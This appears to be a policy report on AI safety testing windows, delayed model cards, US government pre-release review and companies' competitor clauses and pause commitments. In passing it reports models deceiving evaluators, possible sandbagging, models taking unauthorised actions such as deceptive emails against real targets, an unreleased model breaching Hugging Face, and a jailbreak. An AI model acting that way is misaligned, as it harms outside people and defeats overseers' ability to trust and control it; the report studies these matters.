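A short testing window tends to make a model look safer than it is, mainly because a model's failures are hard to interpret and testers need time to examine them. Suppose Halden's new model fails seven of ten hacking tasks. The testers find in the logs that in four of those failures, the model chose the right attack but the test software cut it off. They fix the software and try again, and the model now succeeds at seven tasks instead of three. Evaluators call this work elicitation. Without time for it, the testers would have reported three successes out of ten, and Halden might have released the model with weaker safeguards than it needed.

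The evaluator METR gave a similar warning about OpenAI's o3 model. It said it had tested the model "in a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR had used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, and expected that more effort would produce higher scores. Launch dates aren't the only limit on testing. METR spent about one working day on elicitation for each of several Chinese models, DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, and acknowledged that other scaffolds might have drawn out much more capability.

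A longer window also gives testers time to examine the version that customers will get, and gives the company time to fix what they find. In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found so much of it in an early version of Claude Opus 4 that it advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic trained the model further before launch. If such a warning arrives two days before launch, the company must either postpone the launch or release a model it knows to be faulty.

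### The Financial Times account

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to assess its models. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had about six months to assess GPT-4, which was released in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quoted a current tester who thought the company should grow more cautious as its models improved, "not less".

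Testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into the six months of testing, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. A one-week test would probably have missed them, unless today's tools find such capabilities much faster. Windows Central also cites an earlier report that OpenAI sent out invitations to the GPT-4o launch party in 2024 before its safety team had run its tests.

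The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI was doing less testing of models fine-tuned to show how much help a determined misuser could get with, for example, a biological weapon. OpenAI had committed to these tests, but The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* explained that it had run them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini gave such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model. Within days, OpenAI revised its safety framework, which, as Adler pointed out, no longer required tests of fine-tuned models.

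OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard requires fine-tuning tests, that it followed best practice, and that it documented its methods openly. A former technical employee criticised the company for testing checkpoints, copies of a model saved before training is finished. OpenAI answered that these were nearly identical to the models it released.

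The "six months" and "days" figures probably don't measure the same thing. The first covers all of the testing for GPT-4, while the second is how long particular people had. A tester with four days might be one of several groups working over a month. GPT-4 is also only one release, and perhaps an unusually slow one. Still, eight people with knowledge of the process thought it had become less thorough, which different ways of counting the days would not explain.

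System cards don't settle whether testing periods have shrunk. For example, OpenAI reported in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that the two models resisted known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) about as well as o1 had. That result doesn't show how long anyone spent looking for new jailbreaks.

### Testing time by model

The most useful figures come from outside evaluators. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release. For most other models, the public record shows at best who had access and what kind.

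| Model and release date | Company | Testing time before release | What else is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI | About six months | Some dangers reportedly emerged after two months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI | — | Safety team reportedly had "little time" |
| o1, December 2024 | OpenAI | — | METR tested an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Anthropic | — | METR published an evaluation in April |
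| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | OpenAI | Days, for some testers | METR called its own evaluation relatively short |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI | Four weeks, for METR | OpenAI also answered a checklist of METR's questions |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | OpenAI | — | METR judged it a small step beyond GPT-5 |
| Mythos 5, by June 2026 | Anthropic | — | UK AI Security Institute tested it in July |
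| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI | — | METR had the final version; the UK institute tested it in July |
| Muse Spark 1.1, 2026 | Meta | — | Irregular, an outside company, ran a cybersecurity test |
| Astra, by September 2026 | OpenAI | — | First to reach OpenAI's highest cybersecurity risk level |
| Gemini models | Google | — | Open to US government testing under a May 2026 agreement |
| Grok models | xAI | — | Open to US government testing under a May 2026 agreement |

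A dash means that evidence is missing, not that the test was short. Only three rows give a length, all for OpenAI. They cover different things (a whole programme, some unnamed testers and a single organisation), so they cannot show an industry trend or even a steady decline at OpenAI. Outside involvement also does not always mean testing before release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its GPT-4o evaluation as a partnership with OpenAI, but dates it August 2024, three months after the model came out.

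By some other measures, OpenAI's treatment of METR has improved. For o1, METR worked with an earlier checkpoint. For GPT-5, OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). METR also used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final version, its raw reasoning and a "railfree" variant, apparently one without the usual safeguards. Four weeks with this kind of access may be worth more than a longer period with an early version. However, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication, so what outsiders learn from METR about its access depends partly on OpenAI.

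Testers can miss a lot even with good access before a launch. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after both first became available. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have met the same behaviour. But its researchers didn't fully understand why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets, and a few more days of routine testing might not have explained it.

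### Late and missing safety reports

Some companies also released models before publishing the results of their safety tests. Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published the model card 22 days later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, and said the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card six weeks later.

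A company that hasn't published a report may still have run the tests. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities before the launch. But outsiders couldn't check whether the tests were adequate until xAI published the results, weeks after people had started using the model.

These three cases probably don't show one company copying another. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 while Google's card was still missing, but it had already launched Deep Research, a tool that writes long research reports, about three weeks before the tool's system card came out in February 2025. The two companies also relied on different exceptions, one for experimental releases and one for less advanced models. If the practice had simply spread from one to the other, they would more likely have given the same excuse.

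The releases drew criticism, some of it from competitors. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI for launching Grok 4 without documentation, which suggests they did not consider the practice normal. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international pledge to be open about safety. OpenAI had launched a public web page of safety results in May that included GPT-4.1. California's SB 53 has since made part of the earlier practice mandatory. Developers must publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model, and the largest must describe their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The law sets no minimum testing time, so a company can publish its report on time after only a very short test.

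### Reasons other than competition

Automation could shorten testing without weakening it. A program can try thousands of jailbreaks overnight, a job that once took a team weeks. But according to the Financial Times, OpenAI also narrowed its range of tests, leaving out specially trained versions of its newer models, and automation would not explain that. Automation also helps less with the slower parts of the work, such as inventing a new kind of test or deciding what a strange result means.

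Companies also release models more often, and many are small improvements on the last one, for which a short test can be reasonable. METR had already concluded that models slightly beyond GPT-5 were unlikely to become dangerous by automating AI research or by copying themselves out of human control, so it could treat GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a low-risk step. It estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 162 minutes, though the true figure could be anywhere from 75 to 350 minutes.

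However, small updates add up. If Halden fully tests one model and then releases six updates, each 10% more capable than the last, the sixth is 77% more capable than the model it fully tested. The explanation also fits o3 poorly, because o3 was a major new model and the one the sources complained of having only days to test.

The third possibility is that testing has moved into the training period. If evaluators start on a checkpoint a month before training ends, they may need only a few days with the final model. The total amount of testing does not have to fall, and the company has more time to fix problems. This works as long as the checkpoint closely resembles the final model. OpenAI says its checkpoints do, and it could support the claim by repeating some of the tests on the final model and publishing both sets of results.

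None of these explanations rules out competition. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, and people inside the process are better placed than outsiders to know what drove its deadlines. But they described pressure from rivals' new models, not from rivals' shorter tests. OpenAI would have felt the same pressure if Google had tested each Gemini model for a year but still released it first. Companies in Gan's model similarly race without anyone loosening first. Showing that shorter testing spread from one company to another would require figures, with dates, for Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, and these are missing.

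### Government review before release

Outside access to unreleased models widened in 2026. On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. It had been testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models since 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026), and both companies had renegotiated their agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations so far and notes that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. It gives no minimum testing time. Claims Journal linked the government's growing interest to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose ability to find security flaws had alarmed officials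 in April. That makes it more likely that the agreements had a common cause than that one company copied another.

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that went further by directing officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government early access to "covered frontier models", a category that depends on a classified measure of the models' hacking abilities. The order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows access "for a period of up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".

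The order sets a maximum of 30 days, and that period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which can be well before the public release. News reports often shorten this to "30 days before release", which is misleading. Suppose Halden plans to give its model to a group of trusted banks on 1 October and to the public in November. Under the order, the government could have the model from 1 September, but Halden could also hand it over on 24 September. Because the public release comes later, the government could have the model for much longer than 30 days before the public gets it.

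BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that an abandoned May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days for review and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The order is not binding, unlike the common rule in Gan's model. It explicitly rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence, so a company that agrees to a long review can still fall behind one that refuses.

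Officials presented the finished framework to selected companies on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework includes a 30-day review, with models kept in high-security environments and limits on employees' access to them. These limits could make the review burdensome for a company that uses unreleased models in its own work. Officials also asked for models as close to release as possible, which reduces the risk of testing the wrong version but leaves the developer less time to fix whatever the government finds.

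The framework covers only closed models, which customers can use but not download. Nolan notes that this may help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, since they would face fewer obstacles, and that it leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. Some open-model developers fear the exemption could hurt them, because customers may come to prefer models that look government-approved. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they know little about.

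Events in June had already made people doubt that the system was voluntary. The Commerce Department used an export-control order to force Anthropic to withdraw its new model, Fable 5, days after launch. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that officials were reacting to a jailbreak that got the model to point out security flaws in code. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after CAISI tested a new safety filter and Anthropic agreed to coordinate future launches with the government. Meanwhile, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) records that OpenAI at first gave the model only to a limited number of government-vetted users.

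FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the two episodes amounted to involuntary licensing. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that such limits put America's lead in AI at risk. Supporters of oversight wanted it to be more open to scrutiny. Representative Lori Trahan, quoted by Nolan, wanted a civilian agency in charge, "where it can be seen and questioned". In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute, asked Trump to publish the framework.

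The arrangements are a tightening for the companies involved, since the government can now examine models that they would otherwise have released on their own judgement. It is hard to say how large the tightening is. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting found in September that companies were working largely from memory, because officials had not let them copy or photograph the document, and that they still did not know exactly who would review their models or which models counted. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. The administration later declined to give key documents about it to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

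## Which safety frameworks allow weaker safeguards when a rival's are weaker?

By October 2025, at least six companies had safety frameworks that let them consider rivals' models when deciding how much protection their own models needed. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) identified Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London research group. Some of the frameworks had full competitor clauses with conditions, while others had only a phrase that hinted at one.

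### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

All six companies use some form of marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline. It is easier to estimate than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about how often AI would cause one. Williams and colleagues consider it a sensible approach in general, but they object to using a competitor's model as the baseline.

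Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice trying to make a dangerous toxin has a 1% chance of success with a search engine and a 4% chance with Orrin's poorly protected model. Halden's new model, without safeguards, would raise the chance to 5%. That is four percentage points more than with the search engine, but only one more than with Orrin's model. If Halden releases it, and Pask and then Quill release models that raise the chance to 6% and 7%, each can also report an increase of one point over the model before it. The novice would then be seven times as likely to succeed as with the search engine.

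A fixed baseline would show the whole increase in risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes fixed historical baselines from marginal ones in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). According to Williams and colleagues, the Forum also warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

Other industries rarely judge their safety against their worst competitor. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation compares new systems with existing ones, but it requires the new ones to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. The nearest precedent is biosecurity research, where one more laboratory working on a virus may add little risk if several already do, but those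 laboratories are strictly regulated.

### The clauses in date order

| Date | Company | What could justify weaker safeguards | What happened to the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | An "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless developer | Broadened in October 2024 |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | A rival nearing or passing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Kept in May 2025; policy rewritten in 2026 |
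| 3 February 2025 | Meta | Another model that already makes the same attack possible | Replaced by a broader test in April 2026 |
| 4 February 2025 | Google | Other organisations not adopting similar protocols | Removed in September 2025, though a narrower passage on security remained |
| 8 and 10 February 2025 | Microsoft and Amazon | Existing tools that already give similar help | Included in both companies' first frameworks |
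| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | A rival's dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Still the published version in September 2026 |

Anthropic's first exception was very narrow. It covered a scenario in which "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

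In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer that posed a serious risk to the world by passing, or being about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" then. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and to invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. But it no longer had to consult a government first, and the clause did not require it to remain safer than the rival.

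Google's first framework, from May 2024, did not mention competitors' safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) added that whether the company followed the protocols "may depend" on other AI developers doing much the same. Taken literally, this made the whole framework conditional. Google removed the sentence in September 2025, but kept the right to adjust its recommended security levels if a model was no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

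The security exception is easier to defend than most competitor clauses. Security here mainly means preventing theft of the model's weights, the files needed to run a copy. If a thief can already download an equally capable model, stealing Google's adds little danger. Google published version 3.1 of the framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomed its higher security standard for misuse risks, which covers insiders and well-resourced groups, but criticised the framework for still relying on Google's own judgement.

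Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* made a model's risk level depend partly on what other models could do. A model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if Meta's model and Orrin's could each help terrorists build the same weapon, neither would be unique, so Meta's would not count as critical.

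In April 2026, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a "more rigorous" replacement for its earlier safety framework. The threshold in the new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* depends on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. This is stricter on paper, because a model can meet the threshold even if another company's model also contributes substantially. But Meta still measures weapons risk by the "uplift" a model provides, and the size of any uplift depends on the baseline.

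Microsoft and Amazon wrote less about rivals. Microsoft considers what a model adds to "currently available tools and information", including open-weights models, which anyone can download. Amazon considers whether a model provides help beyond "publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". It is unclear whether that includes other companies' models.

The order of publication is only limited evidence that competitor clauses spread from one company to another. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs within eight days, so they had little time to react to one another's published text. OpenAI had more time, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges drawing on Anthropic's policy for its reporting system and on Meta's framework for its criteria for choosing which risks to track. It does not credit either company for its competitor clause, but OpenAI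 had clearly studied documents that contained similar clauses.

### OpenAI's April 2025 revision

OpenAI's clause has more conditions than the others. It applies when another developer, without comparable safeguards, builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability, OpenAI's two levels of dangerous ability. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened before it adjusts its own safeguards, and it may adjust them only in the same area of risk. For example, a rival's unprotected hacking model would not justify weaker biological safeguards.

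OpenAI must also judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This is a fair warning about what the clause could allow, but it omits most of the conditions. "Critical" also describes the model's capabilities, not the risk that remains after safeguards.

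Another passage in the framework may matter more in practice. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, one factor it considers is "the baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence about rivals' safeguards. This is part of the ordinary approval process, so rivals' deployments can influence a decision without OpenAI invoking the clause. The passage doesn't require OpenAI to announce that influence or to stay more protective than the rival.

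In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks, so a model's ability to change people's minds could no longer trigger the framework's safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. In the framework, OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

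Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society must deal with many aspects of persuasion, but pointed out that OpenAI's 2023 definition of Critical described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. A model that persuasive could plausibly cause severe harm even by OpenAI's newer definition.

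OpenAI did not attribute the removal to competitors. It has since included "harmful manipulation" in its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. However, it calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand.

### Has any company used its clause?

No company appears to have announced using a competitor clause. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but the company had apparently not published a replacement by early December. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still pointed readers to the April 2025 version.

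That summer, OpenAI adopted the kind of restrictions that a competitor clause could help a company avoid. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, an unreleased model. It introduced stricter security requirements and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet them. Another of its unreleased models had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

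OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in one stage of training for models the company planned to release. Its largest planned training run of that type remained on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. In November, OpenAI released two models that it rated Critical for cybersecurity and reported applying "our strongest safeguards yet", according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

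When a model first reached OpenAI's highest risk level, the company tightened its safeguards. This is weak evidence of how it would use the clause, which applies only if a rival has a comparably dangerous model with weaker safeguards, because OpenAI did not say that such a model existed. The other companies' silence is even weaker evidence, because most of their frameworks give too little detail for outsiders to tell how they would compare themselves with rivals.

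OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework might also limit the company's use of the clause. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, and its passages on accepting risk make no exception for cases where rivals have weaker safeguards. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, so the commitment may not limit it much.

### The companies' argument and the knowledge it requires

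Anthropic and OpenAI give the fullest justification for their clauses. Both argue that if a rival's model is equally dangerous and less well protected, people whom the company turns away can get the same help from the rival. The company's safeguards then no longer prevent much harm, so weakening them would add little to the total risk. Anthropic called its own contribution in such a case "small", and OpenAI wrote that a rival's release could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk".

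Williams and colleagues add a motive that none of the frameworks states. Safeguards take time and money, and a company may not want to pay for them if its competitors don't. This gives a company a reason to accept the argument for weaker safeguards too easily, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

To use the argument, a company must know how capable the rival's model is. Companies can find this hard to judge even for their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections while unsure whether the model had reached the threshold that required them. A company knows less about a rival's model and may have to rely on a launch announcement that exaggerates what the model can do.

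The company must also know how well the rival's model is protected. It can see which requests the model refuses, but it may not know how the rival monitors accounts or what the rival removed from the training data. Companies may keep such measures secret, and different methods can work equally well. Companies can learn more by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot.

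A company that overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates the rival's safeguards will think it has more reason to weaken its own. Competitive pressure makes both mistakes more tempting. Even if the company judges both correctly, it must show that weaker safeguards would not raise the total risk.

### Would total risk stay the same?

How much deliberate misuse a company's safeguards prevent depends on how easily people can use a rival's model instead. Suppose 100 people ask Halden's model for help with a cyberattack, and its safeguards stop them all. Its rival Orrin then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. Of the 100, 70 know what Orrin's model can do, and 60 of those manage to switch to it. Halden's safeguards now prevent less harm, but they still stop the other 40 people, so removing them would increase harm.

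Williams and colleagues doubt that every attacker would know about the most dangerous model. Its dangerous abilities may not be public, and some people will use the best-known chatbot. Switching models is probably easy in most cases, but an open model that users must run themselves may require better hardware and more skill than a chatbot on a website.

Attackers can also combine models. Orrin's model might be better at planning an attack and Halden's at writing the code. If so, the 60 people who switched would also benefit if Halden removed its safeguards. Williams and colleagues think a second unprotected model would probably give attackers some further advantage.

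The argument is weakest for accidents, because they increase with the number of people using an unsafe product. Suppose that, without safeguards, either company's model gives one user in 100,000 medical advice that leads to serious injury. Orrin has 10 million users, so its model causes 100 injuries. If Halden, with 40 million users, removes its safeguards too, its model causes another 400. Orrin's model would not have injured those 400 people, because they weren't using it.

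OpenAI's clause covers only the areas of severe risk that its framework tracks, so it doesn't apply to ordinary medical advice. But similar reasoning applies to loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it. Suppose Halden's and Orrin's models each independently have a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that neither does is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1.99%.

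This is almost double the risk from one model. Halden's safeguards lower the total from 1.99% to 1% if Orrin's model is unsafe, and from 1% to zero if it is perfectly safe. They therefore reduce the risk by almost as much in the first case (0.99 percentage points) as in the second (one point).

The calculation depends on whether the two models' risks are independent. The second model adds less risk, and in the extreme case none, if the same hidden flaw would make both fail together, but it might add more if the two could help each other after escaping. A company would have to know which case applied before it could call its own contribution small.

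OpenAI's clause already forbids weaker safeguards if they would meaningfully increase the overall risk, so these objections do not show that it is badly written. But OpenAI makes this judgement itself, under competitive pressure and without a published method.

A company may be legally responsible for harm even when the extra risk really is small. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner could argue that better precautions at its own mine would have changed nothing, yet some courts would hold all five liable. An AI company could be especially vulnerable to such a claim if it recognised a danger, protected people from it, and then reduced the protection because a competitor had done so.

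### Sudden and gradual erosion

Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which competitor clauses could weaken safeguards across the industry. In the first, one company drops its safeguards and several others lower theirs soon afterwards, so the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. In the debt-collection example, each company had to decide that it was worth departing from its own rule. A competitor clause makes that step easier because the company has already reserved the right to take it.

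How far a company can lower its safeguards depends on the wording of its framework. OpenAI's clause requires a company to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to. Companies following this rule could all move close to the least careful developer's level, but none could go below it unless that developer, or another without such a rule, loosened further. Anthropic's 2024 clause set no such minimum.

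The second route is gradual. Each company accepts a small increase in risk, and nobody adds up the increases. If ten companies each accepted an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 9.6%. Williams and colleagues think this could easily go unnoticed unless a regulator or some other body tracked the total.

Both routes remain hypothetical, since no company appears to have said it relied on a competitor clause. A gradual weakening of safeguards would be harder to detect, especially if it happened through ordinary approval decisions, such as those in which OpenAI's committee considers the risk from other companies' models.

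### Open conditions or quiet exceptions?

Defenders of competitor clauses can reply that a company without one can still weaken its safeguards by rewriting its framework, often without explaining what changed, as Zhu found. OpenAI has told the public when it might lower its safeguards in response to a rival, and has promised to announce it if it does. If it lowered them in secret, critics could point to a broken commitment.

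An open clause may also discourage rivals from loosening their safeguards. A developer that expects OpenAI to follow has less to gain from loosening first, much as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can restrain one another. This works only if rivals believe that OpenAI would notice their change and be willing to follow it.

The defence is strongest for the clause itself, which requires OpenAI to make a public announcement and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. It is weaker for the framework as a whole, because OpenAI can take rivals' safeguards into account in routine decisions without meeting either requirement. Stating the clause openly also means that an employee who objects to matching a careless rival can no longer argue that the company had ruled it out.

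## Why did Anthropic withdraw its promise to pause, and did rivals follow?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training or releasing more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It argued that if it paused alone, developers with weaker safeguards would take the lead. No rival seems to have publicly withdrawn a similar promise in response. Anthropic delayed its next model in November despite having withdrawn the promise.

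### What the old policy promised

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out ascending AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards for models of a certain capability. The third level, ASL-3, mainly guards against people with modest resources using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. If its models became too capable for its safeguards, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", wording that Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes from an old online argument. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

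Some staff defended the promise as firm. In an argument that Mowshowitz reproduces, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

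The policy's text was less absolute than that. Anthropic could revise it, and it had always included an exception in case competitors acted recklessly, which Anthropic widened in 2024. Anthropic had also started to back away from its commitments before 2026. Hubinger had cited a commitment to work out, by the time the company reached ASL-3, what would make it halt after that. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in March 2025, two months before it first applied ASL-3, the company dropped its commitment to define each level's tests in advance.

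### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, the policy recommends that the developer make a strong argument that even a leading state's hackers could not steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious security projects, keep records of all its critical development work, examine the model's behaviour and publish what it finds.

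The change loosened Anthropic's policy because the company may now train or release a future model that the old promise would have prohibited. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and it promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 regardless of what competitors do.

It also added two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic calls public targets and "not hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from all its public models and some it uses only internally. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, must also approve the report.

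These are real additions, but Anthropic mostly reviews its own work. It must seek outside review only if a report covers an extremely capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

### When Anthropic must still delay

An appendix to version 3.0 describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour creates obligations for Anthropic. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

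| Situation | What must be true | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| All relevant competitors have strong safeguards | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it does |
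| One competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that copying it would cost no more than it cost the competitor | A "significant effort" to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

The appendix leaves out the situation that Anthropic fears most, a close race in which some rivals are careless. Suppose three competing companies, Halden, Orrin and Pask, are each a few months from a highly capable model, and Halden has adopted the same policy as Anthropic. Orrin has strong safeguards and Pask has weak ones. Halden isn't clearly ahead, and its competitors don't all have strong safeguards, so neither promise to delay applies. If Orrin has a better filter that Halden could copy cheaply, Halden must try to copy it, but it may release its model before it finishes. If Pask went out of business, Halden's only remaining competitor would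 have strong safeguards, so Halden would have to wait until it was as safe as Orrin.

The obligation to delay therefore doesn't apply if even one rival near the front is careless, or if Anthropic lacks the clear or strong evidence about other companies that both promises require. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information and will have to use its judgement.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that this reverses Anthropic's starting point. The company used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors lacked similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to raise them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Mowshowitz adds that the 2024 exception applied when a rival reached a danger threshold, whereas Anthropic may now be the first to cross one.

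### Revisions up to July 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, without changing the three situations. In version 3.1, in April, it stated that it might pause even when the appendix did not require it, which it said had been true all along. In the current text, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing in such cases, which still leaves the decision to the company. Version 3.2, later that month, tightened the policy by letting the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

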